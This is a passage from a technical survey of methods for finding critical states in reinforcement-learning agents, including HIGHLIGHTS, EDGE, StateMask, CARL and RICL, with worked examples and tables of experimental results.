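Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three agents that had learned to play a version of Pac-Man. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes and scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents, without seeing their scores, and picked the one they would want to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. For comparison, they also watched summaries made of random clips and summaries made of the first clips of a game, which are what a viewer with limited time would see by watching from the start.

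| Participants | Comparison | Odds ratio for picking the better agent |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | HIGHLIGHTS against first clips | 12.09 |
| 40 | HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 2.38 |
| 48 | HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 3.06 |
| 48 | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 5.15 |
| 48 | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, for the two weaker agents | 4.2 |

An odds ratio of 2.38 would raise a person who is right 60% of the time to about 78%. The very large odds ratio against first clips reflects how misleading those clips were as much as how well HIGHLIGHTS worked. They were especially misleading for the easiest pair (200 against 2,000 episodes), apparently because the best agent took more risks early in the game. Random clips were a stronger baseline. HIGHLIGHTS beat them significantly only for the pair trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes in the first experiment, but for all three pairs in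 the second. The diversity variant improved on plain HIGHLIGHTS only for the hardest pair.

People's confidence did not reliably match their accuracy. In the second experiment, participants were clearly better at picking agents with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but no more confident. They were more confident about the easiest pair with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with plain HIGHLIGHTS, but not significantly more accurate. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may consider a short summary sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

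Another problem is that five clips chosen for their high stakes can't show how often an event happens. Several participants said they rejected the weakest agent because one clip showed a ghost catching it. They happened to be right, but ghosts sometimes catch good players too. Amir and Amir conclude that a summary should also convey how likely each situation is.

### Using critical states to check a robot

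HIGHLIGHTS uses the agent's own value estimates because they are available. Huang and colleagues use the agent's view deliberately. They propose showing future users the states that a robot's policy treats as critical, so that users can compare them with the states they consider critical themselves. A self-driving car that treats stopping at an empty crosswalk as critical has learned something wrong, even if it has never had an accident. If the car doesn't treat a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk as critical, the user knows to be ready to take the wheel in that situation.

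In their first study, 72 people judged policies for Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Five groups each saw a set of critical states that the researchers had assembled by hand. One set was correct, and the others each had a single flaw, such as a missing critical state, a harmless state presented as critical, or a wrong move. A sixth group was told only that the policy "wins in 95% of cases". Everyone then said in which of six positions they would take control from the policy. The ball was about to reach the paddle in two of these, and participants agreed that only those two were critical.

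Seeing a wrong move sharply reduced trust (p < 0.0001 on all three rating questions). Missing or superfluous critical states did not significantly reduce it. Almost half of the people who had seen the policy act correctly in positions much like the two critical ones still chose to take control in the critical ones, though they tended to do so less often than people who had only the 95% figure.

The weak response to missing states is a problem for the method because users have to notice what a summary leaves out. If a summary never showed the robot beside the key, the robot's owner could infer that it attaches little value to the key, but only if she knew the key existed and thought to look for it.

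The second study used two driving policies trained for 10,000 and 3,000 iterations. Their crash rates were similar, one per 700 and one per 640 time steps, but the less trained policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other had mastered. From 10,000 recorded steps per policy, the researchers took the most critical tenth, sorted it into ten clusters and showed the most critical state of each. Each of the sixty participants saw these states, a one-minute recording or randomly chosen states.

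Only the people who saw critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). They also rated the better policy as more trustworthy, but that difference was not significant. They took control from both policies less often than the other groups did. Huang and colleagues count this as building trust, but the result is mixed because the test included situations where the worse policy was known to fail.

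### When the gap misleads

The largest-minus-smallest formula gives full weight to the worst action, even if no agent would ever take it. Suppose the robot could climb out of a window in the corridor for a reward of −100. No trained robot does this, but the option raises the gap in the corridor from 0 to 104, so HIGHLIGHTS would fill its clips with the robot walking down an uneventful corridor. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may make little sense when there are many possible actions.

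Using the mean reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With the window, the corridor scores 34.67, still far above the bridge's 9.33. The mean also depends on how finely the explainer divides the actions. If the robot could step to either side of the bridge in five different ways, all of them fatal, the bridge's score would rise from 9.33 to 12.73, although the bridge would be no more dangerous. This matters for agents with continuous controls, such as the one in the driving study, where Huang and colleagues had to divide the steering range into 200 actions.

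*Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) scores a state by how much choosing an action reduces the variance of the return, counting every action as equally likely. For the robot, this is the variance of the Q-values, which is 9 beside the key, 0 in the corridor and 43.6 on the bridge. The order is the same as before, and the window would distort this score too. The method then treats the top 10% of states as critical, so some states will qualify even in a task where hardly any choice matters.

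*Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) considers only small disturbances to the policy's action. Its method, SCRIM, is for policies that imitate an expert's demonstrations. It trains an adversary to add these disturbances, along with an estimate of the resulting values, and uses both to score the states in the demonstrations. The robot's window would no longer count, because a small disturbance wouldn't send a walking robot through it. A narrow bridge would score high and a wide one low, which is closer to what people usually mean by a dangerous spot. But the adversary has to practise in the environment, so SCRIM can't be run from logs alone.

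Even with sensible actions, the gap tends to be largest at moments when one step makes an immediate difference. Luss and colleagues, whose strategic states mark intermediate goals, computed it for Pac-Man and found that the highest-scoring states had Pac-Man right next to the food or close to a ghost. These states are useful for seeing what the agent does, but they don't show where it was heading or how it got there.

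The most serious weakness is that a poor agent also has poor estimates. If the robot gave up on the key early in training, with an estimate of 3 for taking it and 4 for skipping it, the gap beside the key is 1 instead of 6. The error that makes the robot skip the key also makes the moment look unimportant, so the summary leaves out a moment the owner needs to see. Amir and Amir raise this possibility for their less trained agents and suggest combining the importance scores of several agents. Another option is to replace the agent's action and observe the result, as StateMask does. Its developers compared it with value-based selection.

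### Does confidence or hesitation mark a critical state?

The low-entropy definition rests on a particular kind of training. An agent trained only to maximise its return may become almost deterministic, and then its entropy is close to zero everywhere and every state counts as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their driving policies to maximise the return plus a bonus for acting randomly:

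reward + α × entropy of the policy

The agent collects the bonus by acting randomly where its choice makes little difference, and gives it up where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. At the optimum, such a policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α). With α = 3 and the Q-values kept as in the table, the entropy is 0.37 beside the key, 0.69 in the corridor and 0.10 on the bridge. The bonus is therefore designed to make entropy low where the value gap is large. Even so, Huang and colleagues found Q-values more reliable than entropy in practice, because a policy can collect the bonus through quirks of the environment. For instance, if the environment caps steering commands at a maximum, a policy can randomly vary its commands beyond that maximum without changing what the car does.

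Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, reach the opposite conclusion for language-model agents. They studied agents that answer questions by searching, opening web pages and reading them. To measure how critical a state was, they had the agent choose an action there several times, finished each run using the agent's most probable outputs, and computed the standard deviation of the final reward. In more than half of the 294 states, drawn from 70 tasks, the choice of action had almost no influence on the result, while around 10% of states had a standard deviation above 0.4.

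The agents were *less* certain in the critical states (p = 0.002, Cliff's delta = 0.42). Ignoring ties, that delta means a randomly chosen critical state had higher entropy than a randomly chosen uncritical one about 71% of the time. States before an agent searched or opened a page were more critical than those before it read or answered, and early states generally mattered more than late ones.

Shen and colleagues then used entropy to choose where a training algorithm should branch off and try alternatives. For a model with 4 billion parameters and up to 32 actions per question, the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, rose from 57.4 under a standard method to 59.2, even though the new method learned from 32 actions per question instead of 115. In a setting with at most 10 actions, branching at random states instead of high-entropy ones lowered the score from 58.4 to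 56.2. Entropy is therefore useful for deciding where to focus training, but at 71% it is much less dependable as a label for a single state.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they define "critical" differently. Huang and colleagues count every action the agent could take, while Shen and colleagues count only those it is likely to take. On the bridge, the robot always goes straight, so choosing again never changes the result, and the bridge scores 0 on Shen and colleagues' measure despite its 14-point gap. Beside the key, the robot takes the key one time in ten, so the standard deviation of the return is 6 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 1.8. The corridor also scores 0, although the robot's entropy is highest there. High entropy doesn't show whether the agent's options lead to different results or all lead to the same one.

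The ranking is easy to reverse by mistake. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) has no Q-values to work with and describes selecting states by negative entropy, citing Huang and colleagues. But the formula it gives is for ordinary entropy, which ranks the states in the opposite order.

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) offers a third definition: critical states are those where adjusting the policy would bring the largest gains. Its score measures how far an improved policy π differs from the current policy π₀ in a state:

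Σ π(a|s) ln [π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)]

The improved policy multiplies the current probability of each action by e^(A/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here A is the action's advantage (its Q-value minus the average under the current policy), and β controls the size of the change. With β = 3, the robot's probability of taking the key rises from 10% to about 45%, which gives a score of 0.41. The corridor and the bridge both score 0, because the robot has nothing to gain in the corridor and already does the right thing on the bridge.

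The method, called RICL, estimates the improvement with a second language model, which reads what happened after a state and writes advice. RICL adds this advice to the agent's prompt and compares the agent's action probabilities with and without it. The researchers tested RICL with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the agent in a corridor of ten cells with a key at one end and a door at the other, where they could calculate the correct scores. These scores had two peaks, one at picking up the key and one at an earlier state where the agent should have headed towards the key. The earlier state was critical only because this particular agent tended to go wrong there. RICL found both peaks. When the researchers instead had a language model read 1,000 runs and name the critical state in each, only picking up the key stood out.

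| Measure | Question it answers | Highest score for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Largest minus smallest Q-value | How much could the worst available action cost? | Bridge |
| Largest minus mean Q-value | How much better is the best action than a random one? | Bridge |
| Entropy | How undecided is the agent? | Corridor |
| CARL's standard deviation | How much does the result depend on which of its likely actions the agent happens to take? | Beside the key |
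| RICL's divergence | Where would an improvement change the agent's behaviour most? | Beside the key |

The last two rows give the answer that the disappointed owner wants, but both measures find only mistakes that an agent makes some of the time. If the robot always skipped the key, choosing again would always give "skip", and CARL's score would be 0. The update rule above could never make the robot take the key either, because it multiplies the probability of taking it, which would be zero. Detecting a mistake that the agent always makes requires knowing the value of the action it never takes.

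*Critical-State RL* (2026), which studies language models that use tools over many turns, also defines a critical state relative to a particular policy, as well as a reference policy. It adds the practical condition that evidence of whether the agent handled the situation well must appear within a few turns. Without that limit, one could use the final result of the run as the label for any state.

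### Other reasons to show a moment

High stakes are only one reason a moment might interest a viewer. In *Summarizing agent strategies*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) add coverage of different situations, how likely those situations are to occur and, for someone choosing between two agents, the states where the agents disagree. They also propose choosing examples from which a learner could reconstruct the rest of the policy. But people may generalise from examples differently from the algorithm that picked them, and in the paper's experiments with simulated learners, such a mismatch often led to poor reconstructions.

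Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tested a range of such criteria on people. Some need only counts from the log, such as how often the agent visited a state and how evenly it spread its choices there. Others use estimated values to find local maxima, which are states at least as good as any that can follow them, and local minima, which are at least as bad. They also looked for the most likely path from a minimum to a maximum. Rare states can be informative too. If the robot takes the key in 10 runs out of 100, a clip of a rare state could show the owner the door that the usual runs never reach.

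They trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. One agent was well tuned and reached level 4.6 on average. Another could see cars from too far away, became overcautious and reached level 2.0. The third received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river and never got across. The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77, each of whom saw 6 of 11 kinds of summary. The table shows how far participants' relative ratings of the agents were from the agents' actual relative performance, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

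| Clips shown | Which agents reach high levels | Which agents need help |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent states | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent states | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of each kind | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One path from a minimum to a maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |

People who saw only frequent states judged accurately which agents were good but were badly wrong about which needed help. For those who saw only infrequent states, the reverse was true. Showing a mix of the two worked well for both questions. Adding more kinds of clip did not, and participants who saw one of each kind were also the least confident. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the variety confused them and that too many of the clips showed the agents in difficulty.

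None of the summaries showed what was wrong with the third agent. People thought it needed practice everywhere, but its main difficulty was jumping onto the logs in the river. The clips could show the frog staying on the grass until a car hit it, but not the penalty that kept it away from the water.

In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025) use the value gap to rank whole runs. They multiply the gap in each state by a second factor and average the result over the run. The most successful factor they tried was closeness to the goal, |V(s) / V(final state)|, where V is the estimated value of a state. They collected runs from throughout the training of two agents, one that swings a jointed arm upwards (Acrobot) and one that lands a spacecraft (LunarLander), and looked at the five top-ranked runs.

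| | Gap only | Gap × closeness to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot: average steps (fewer is better) | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| LunarLander: average reward | 116.87 | 207.13 |
| LunarLander: average steps | 1,000 | 319.2 |

In LunarLander, the gap alone selected runs that hit the 1,000-step time limit, while the combined score selected successful landings. The researchers then took the best of the top-ranked runs. At each state along it, they forbade the action the agent had taken and let the agent continue from there. For the run chosen by the combined score, the Acrobot alternatives all took longer and the LunarLander alternatives all earned less. For the run chosen by the gap alone, some alternatives were better than the original.

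This is a good check that the chosen run was hard to improve by changing one step. The ranking itself may not be needed, because anyone who wants the most successful runs can sort the log by reward. The average also doesn't show which step mattered. The method works best on a mixture of good and bad runs, and Clifford F and colleagues found it less informative for a fully trained agent, whose runs are nearly all of the same quality. For such agents, they suggest looking for the few critical states within a single run.

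## Learning from recorded episodes which moments predict the outcome

If the recordings include the outcome of each run, an explainer can fit a model that predicts the return from the steps, then check which steps the prediction depends on. This method doesn't require the agent's policy or value estimates, so it is useful when the Q-values are unavailable or reflect the agent's mistakes.

For the robot, the simplest such model is a weighted sum:

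predicted return = b + w₁ × (took the key) + w₂ × (walked on the left) + w₃ × (went straight on the bridge)

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true of the run and 0 otherwise. Suppose the robot took the key in half of the recorded runs, picked a side of the corridor at random, and always went straight on the bridge. The weights that minimise the squared prediction errors are then 6 for the key and 0 for the corridor. The weight for the bridge is undetermined because its bracket is 1 in every run. Setting b = 4 and w₃ = 0 gives the same predictions as setting b = 0 and w₃ = 4. A method that penalises large weights will choose w₃ = 0. The bridge is the most dangerous place in the building, but it gets no weight because the robot's behaviour there never varied. The explanation is therefore useful only to the owner who had hoped for 10, not to the one who had feared −10.

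### Dividing the return among the steps

Real episodes can have hundreds of steps, and each state may be an image, so researchers replace the weighted sum with a neural network. In the usual version, which Xiao and Jiao (2025), in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, take as their starting point, a network R assigns a number to every state and action. Training minimises the average over the recorded episodes of

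(return − sum of R(s, a) over all steps)²

Many divisions of the return can fit equally well. The robot's state on the bridge includes whether it has the key, so the network could assign the extra 6 points to picking up the key or to crossing the bridge with it. Neighbouring steps are also hard to tell apart. Xiao and Jiao measured the correlation between the rewards of consecutive steps in eleven simulated robot tasks and found that it was above 0.9 in three of them. They also describe a method that gives every step an equal share of the return, which can help an agent learn but doesn't single out any moment.

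*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2019) uses a recurrent network, which reads the episode one step at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. After every step, the network predicts the final return, and the step's credit is the change in the prediction. For the robot, the prediction starts at 7, the average of 10 and 4. It rises to 10 if the robot takes the key and falls to 4 if it doesn't, for a credit of +3 or −3. The corridor and the bridge get 0. If the predictions are perfect, each credit equals the difference between two consecutive Q-values, even though the method isn't given the Q-values.

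The network could still ignore the key until the end, when the final state shows whether the robot has it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the "explaining away" problem. They solve it by feeding the network mainly the differences between consecutive steps. The change in the gripper appears only when the robot picks up the key, so the network has to record it then.

RUDDER is meant to speed up training when rewards arrive late. In the Atari game Bowling, it moved credit from the end of the episode to the actions that steered the ball, and the average score rose from 56 to 192. But a higher score is only weak evidence that the credits are in the right places. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that how the return is divided doesn't change which policies are best, so an agent can in principle learn from a poor division too. They also warn that prediction errors can produce spurious credits.

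The amount of data needed can be very large. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study the related problem of learning a good policy from logs that contain only one result per episode. They prove that the number of episodes required can grow with the fourth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length can multiply it by 16. If a run succeeds only when every step succeeds, the number can double with each added step, reaching about a billion runs for 30 steps. Their results showing that efficient learning is possible also require the recordings to cover the states and actions that the best policy would use. Logs of language-model agents often record only success or failure, which makes it hard to find the failing step without labels.

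### How EDGE works

In *EDGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) designed a predictor specifically for explanation. It takes the states, actions and final rewards of many episodes and outputs an importance weight for each time step.

At each step, a recurrent encoder takes the state and action and produces a short list of numbers, *h*, that summarises the episode so far. A small network converts the final *h* into *e*, a summary of the whole episode.

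The second component is a Gaussian process, which models an unknown function by specifying how strongly its values at any two points are correlated. The formula for this correlation is called a kernel. EDGE adds together one kernel for steps and one for episodes:

k = α₁² × similarity of the two steps' *h* + α₂² × similarity of the two episodes' *e*

Each similarity is 1 for identical lists and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The learned constants α₁ and α₂ set the influence of the two parts. The Gaussian process assigns each step t a value f(t), and steps that resemble each other, or belong to similar episodes, tend to get similar values.

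Third, a linear predictor combines these values:

predicted return = w₁ f(1) + w₂ f(2) + … + w_T f(T)

The weights w are the explanation. For games that end in a win or a loss, the model has one set of weights for each result and converts the sums into probabilities. A penalty on large weights pushes unimportant ones towards zero.

An exact Gaussian process compares every recorded step with every other, and the computation required grows with the cube of the number of steps. One of the test games had 31,900 training episodes of 200 steps each, or 6.38 million steps. EDGE therefore learns a small set of representative points, called inducing points, and compares the steps with those, using 600 for this game. According to the supplement to *EDGE*, using more points improved accuracy and fidelity but lengthened training. In one game, training took 13.9% longer with 600 points than with 200.

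The weights belong to positions in the episode, so step 40 has the same weight in every game. To explain a particular game, Guo and colleagues suggest also highlighting the steps that correlate strongly with the important positions. They tried a version whose weights depend on the episode, but its fidelity was slightly worse.

Another difficulty is that the episode kernel can predict the result without identifying any particular moment. It adds the same amount to f(t) at every step of an episode, so its contribution to the prediction depends only on the sum of the weights, not on how they are distributed across steps. The summary *e* comes from a network that processes the whole game, including the ending. In two of the three main test games, the episode summaries formed two clusters, one of wins and one of losses.

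EDGE predicted the results of new recordings with at least 99% accuracy in all three games, but the recordings show how each game ended, which makes the result easier to predict. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. Players always lose points in Pong by missing the ball, so a useful explanation would identify the earlier mistake that left the paddle out of position.

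### Critical frames without recorded actions

Some recordings are only videos. For these, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, developed the Deep State Identifier, which has two networks. One predicts the return from the frames. The other, the detector, gives each frame a score between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the frame by that score, so a frame with score 0 is blanked out. Three terms guide the detector's training:

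- The predictor should still be accurate when it receives only the frames the detector has kept.
- The sum of the scores should be small.
- The predictor should do badly on the frames the detector has removed.

The two networks train in alternation, and afterwards the detector works alone.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector in a grid world where an agent has to fetch a key and open a locked room. They labelled the critical frames by hand, and the detector reached an F1 score of 80.3% against those labels (F1 penalises both missed frames and false alarms). With only the first term, it reached 69.0%. Frames around opening a door scored 81% on average if the agent had the key and 67% if it didn't, so the detector took earlier events into account. But ordinary frames also averaged 54%, so the scores are better for ranking frames than for deciding whether a given frame matters.

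The second and third terms can conflict. Once the robot has the key, every later frame may show it. One of these frames is enough to predict the return, so the second term favours keeping just one, possibly one from the corridor, while the third favours keeping them all. The balance between the terms therefore affects which moment looks critical.

Videos also make it harder to tell what the agent did. In *Learning from the Unseen*, Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026) show how to use the next state in place of a hidden action when estimating how good a policy is, and warn that standard methods can be biased if the recorded actions are inaccurate. For example, we can infer that a robot picked up a key if the key is now in its gripper, but a robot whose gripper jammed may look just like one that never reached for the key.

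### Replacing a stretch of actions

To measure the fidelity of an explanation, Guo and colleagues disturb the run at the steps it highlights. They take the K most important steps and find the longest unbroken stretch among them. Then they replay the recorded actions up to that stretch, substitute random actions throughout it, and let the agent finish the game. If the stretch has length l in an episode of length T, and the final reward changes by d, the score is

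log(l / T) − log(|d| / largest possible change)

A lower score is better. A stretch that makes up 10% of the episode and changes the reward by half the maximum scores log 0.1 − log 0.5 = log 0.2, or about −1.61. A stretch twice as long that changes the reward by the full maximum gets the same score. The score doesn't depend on whether the reward rises or falls, and it isn't finite if the reward doesn't change. Although EDGE needs only recordings, this test also needs the agent and a simulator.

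Applied to the robot, the test contradicts the fitted weights. Take a recorded run with the key and a return of 10. Each choice is a third of the episode, and the largest possible change is 20. A random action beside the key skips it half the time, which changes the return by 3 on average and gives a score of 0.80. A random action on the bridge is a step off the side two times out of three, which changes the return by 13.3 on average and gives a score of −0.69. The bridge, with a weight of 0, does much better than the key, with a weight of 6. The fit identifies what distinguished the recorded runs from each other, whereas the test measures the damage done by random behaviour that never occurred in them. (StateMask uses random replacements to find the important moments in the first place.)

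### Results in three games

Guo and colleagues tested EDGE on Pong and two games in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker, and in Kick-And-Defend, a kicker tries to score against a goalkeeper. They compared it with RUDDER and three standard ways of extracting importance from a recurrent network: saliency (how sensitive the output is to each input), attention weights, and a "rationale" network that selects part of the input. EDGE had the best fidelity scores in all three games.

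They then tested two uses of the explanations. In the attack test, they forced the agent to act randomly at 30 time steps that were important across many games. In the patching test, they replayed each lost game ten times, with random actions at five consecutive important steps. They stored the states and actions from winning replays in a table. The patched agent follows the table in any state it lists and its old policy elsewhere. The numbers below are changes in win rate, in percentage points.

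| Game | Attack: EDGE | Attack: best rival | Patching: EDGE | Patching: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −65.5 | −30.3 (saliency) | +2.8 | +1.9 (RUDDER) |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −35.1 | −33.9 (attention) | +2.9 | +1.8 (RUDDER) |
| Kick-And-Defend | −43.5 | −41.2 (attention) | +1.2 | +1.2 (rationale) |

Each number is an average of only three runs. EDGE's lead over the best rival was statistically significant for the attack on Pong (p = 0.003) and for patching in You-Shall-Not-Pass (p = 0.005), but not in the other four comparisons. The gains from patching are small, partly because the same state can occur in both won and lost games, so a stored action that helps win one game may lose another. Replaying each lost Pong game 20 times raised the gain to 4.8 points, but replaying it 30 times lowered the gain to 0.8.

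EDGE led to a more useful repair in a game where a runner's opponent had learned to fall down deliberately, which made the runner stumble. Hiding the opponent from the runner at the steps EDGE highlighted in lost games raised the runner's win rate by 35.3 percentage points, compared with 25.4 for the best competing method.

Liu and colleagues followed the same protocol for the Pong attack and reported that the Deep State Identifier lowered the win rate by 77.7 points, or 85.9 when it had learned from videos of several policies. Attacking 30 states chosen at random lowered it by about 55 points (their table omits the minus sign). If the two set-ups are comparable, EDGE beat random choice by only about ten points, and all four of its rivals did worse than random. *EDGE*'s supplement also tests a simple method that does use the policy, attacking where the probabilities of the most and least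 likely actions differ most. This lowered the win rate by 62.3 points, not significantly less than EDGE's 65.5 (p = 0.17).

The supplement also reports that EDGE had better fidelity than choosing the steps with the highest estimated state value. This comparison does not test EDGE against the value gap, because a state can have a high value even if every action in it is equally good.

Critical moments found for one agent may not apply to another. Liu and colleagues trained their detector on videos of one Pong policy, then used it to choose when to attack a policy trained from a different random seed. These attacks lowered the win rate by 31 points, while attacks at random states lowered it by 63. With a detector trained on several policies, the drop was 85 points.

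### Hidden common causes

A step that does vary can still get a misleading weight if there is an unobserved confounder, like the robot's version in the corridor example. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a medical example in which a doctor chooses a dose based partly on the patient's sensitivity, which also affects recovery but isn't in the records.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately created this problem in Pong. An expert agent saw the whole screen, but the recordings hid the opponent's side. The expert tended to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked better in the recordings than they are. A deep Q-network trained on these recordings scored −20.8, about the same as random play. Confounding may not be the only reason for the low score, because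 a network that learned by playing the game with the opponent's side hidden also scored −20.8. Both networks trained for a million steps.

Confounding can reverse a conclusion. In *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025), the same three researchers describe a walking robot that is either stable or unstable. The demonstrators know the step size needed to stay balanced, but the log omits it. The true value of being stable is 5.5, against 5.0 for being unstable. Recordings of a skilled demonstrator give 10 for both, and recordings of an incompetent one give −42 for stable and −23 for unstable. An explainer using the incompetent demonstrator's recordings would make stability look harmful, however many recordings there were.

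For Pong, Li and colleagues assumed the worst about what would have happened whenever the expert chose a different action. The network trained this way scored 21.0. The same reasoning shows that the key's weight of 6 establishes little if there may be a hidden common cause. The robot took the key in half of the runs and earned 10 in each. If someone had forced it to take the key in the other half, those runs could have returned anything from −10 to 10, so the average over all runs would be between 0 and 10. Forcing it always to skip the key would give an average between −3 and 7. The effect of the key is therefore between −7 and +13 points, a range that includes zero.

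Unlike someone studying doctors, an investigator of a software agent can log everything the policy receives, including its memory. Any remaining variation in its actions then comes from the policy's own randomness, so she can compare runs in which it received the same input but acted differently. This comparison is impossible when the policy always acts the same way, as with a robot that always goes straight on the bridge.

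## Testing moments by replacing the agent's actions

An investigator who can rerun the agent can change its actions herself instead of waiting for its behaviour to vary. For example, she can override the robot's step on the bridge, let the policy continue from there, and measure how much the return changes. Because she sets the action, the difference can't come from a hidden factor that influences both the action and the return.

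Her findings still depend on which action she substitutes, how many steps she overrides in the same run, and whether she records the direction of the change or only its size.

### Borrowing from software testing

Spectrum-based fault localisation helps programmers find bugs by running a program on many tests and recording which lines each test executes. Programmers mainly suspect the lines that run often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) applies this technique to agents, with states in place of lines of code.

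The user first chooses a pass condition, such as a return of at least 4, and a default action, such as "repeat the previous action" or "act at random". The algorithm then produces a large number of altered runs, called mutants. When the agent first reaches a state, the algorithm decides by chance whether to override the policy there with the default action (with a probability of 20% in most of the experiments), and it keeps to that decision if the agent comes back. For each state, it counts how many passing and failing runs kept the policy's action there and how many overrode it. Four standard formulas turn these counts into scores. One of them, Tarantula, becomes

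score = share of passing runs that kept the action ÷ (share of passing runs that kept it + share of failing runs that kept it)

The paper gives the formulas in the form used to find bugs, where high scores go to whatever is associated with failure. The formulas here swap passing and failing, which is necessary to rank the decisions that success depends on.

Suppose the robot always skips the key and goes straight, the default is a random action, and there are 1,500 mutant runs. The algorithm overrides the step on the bridge in 300 runs, and the robot falls in 200 of those. The robot took the policy's step on the bridge in 1,200 of the 1,300 passing runs and in none of the failing runs, so the bridge scores 1. The key and the corridor both score 0.5, because overriding the policy there makes no difference to whether a run passes.

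If we raise the pass condition to a return of 10, only runs in which a random action happened to pick up the key can pass, so no passing run kept the policy's choice beside the key. The state beside the key therefore scores 0, below the corridor (0.5) and the bridge (0.54). The robot's only mistake is ranked last, so an owner who reads only the top few entries will miss it.

Pouget and colleagues checked their rankings by building "pruned" policies, which follow the original policy in the top-ranked states and take a default action everywhere else. The table shows how much of the original policy they had to keep to recover 90% of its performance when the default was to repeat the previous action.

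| Environment | States kept | Steps that follow the original policy | The same share of steps with a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 22% | 69% |
| Pong | 21% | 42% | 78% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 76% | 98% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 93% | 100% |

The CartPole result is impressive, but in Space Invaders the 30% of states that the policy kept were the ones the agent visited most, so pruning hardly simplified anything. In 6 of the 23 Atari games, no pruned policy reached 90%, partly because the agent entered states that the ranking had never covered and took the default action there. The figures also somewhat overstate the method's performance, since they use whichever of the four formulas did best at each point.

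Another experiment compared a good CartPole policy with a poor one. The two chose the same action in about 64% of all states, but in 80% of the tenth ranked most important. The poor policy therefore already handled most of the top-ranked states well, and its weaknesses were mainly in lower-ranked ones.

### Learning where random actions do no harm

Counting passes and failures requires the agent to visit the same state many times, so the Atari experiments had to shrink the screen to 18 × 14 coarse pixels. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a neural network, the mask, that can score states it has never seen. The mask takes the current state as input and outputs the probability of overriding the agent. An override replaces the agent's chosen action with a different one picked at random. The agent's policy stays fixed throughout.

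The goal is to override the agent without changing how well it does on average:

minimise | average return with the mask − average return without it |

A step's importance is the probability that the mask keeps the agent's action rather than replacing it with a random one. In Pong, for example, the mask can make the paddle move at random while the ball flies towards the opponent, but not when the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle.

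The developers treat the mask as a reinforcement-learning agent with two actions, "keep" and "override", and the original agent as part of its environment. They first estimate the original agent's return from 500 runs. Then they repeatedly run the masked agent, estimate how each "keep" or "override" affected the return, and update the mask with proximal policy optimisation.

If each update simply raised the return when it was too low and lowered it when it was too high, the return could swing back and forth forever. StateMask therefore limits each update. If the original robot gets a return of 4 and the masked one gets 3, the next update should raise the masked robot's return, but not above 5, because that would widen the gap between the two. A multiplier λ, which starts at 0, enforces the limit. It grows when the estimated return exceeds the limit, and once it passes 1, the update lowers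 the return instead of raising it. Cheng and colleagues prove that an update within these limits can't widen the gap, although the working algorithm replaces some of the exact limits with approximations.

A mask that never overrides anything would have a gap of zero but explain nothing. To rule this out, the theory requires a minimum rate of overriding, and the algorithm adds a small bonus, w × the probability of overriding, to the objective. But the supplement to *StateMask* lists w as 0 in five of the ten test games. In those games, when overriding a step was harmless, the objective didn't favour it over leaving the step alone.

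### Results in ten games

Cheng and colleagues tested StateMask on tasks including balancing a pole (CartPole), StarCraft II, Connect 4 and the card game DouDizhu. The masked agents' average returns differed from the originals' by a mean of 5.17%, ranging from 0.00% in CartPole to 14.98% in DouDizhu.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how often each mask intervened, since a mask that never intervened would score 0%. The percentages also depend on how close the original return is to zero. On a scale from −1 to 1, the 11% error in Breakthrough, a board game, is about 0.11, while the 2.58% error in You-Shall-Not-Pass is about 0.003.

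For the opposite check, *StateMask* used EDGE's fidelity test, disturbing the steps that each method ranked highest. The StateMask method had the best score in all ten games. *StateMask* reverses the sign of the score, so higher is better, unlike in *EDGE*.

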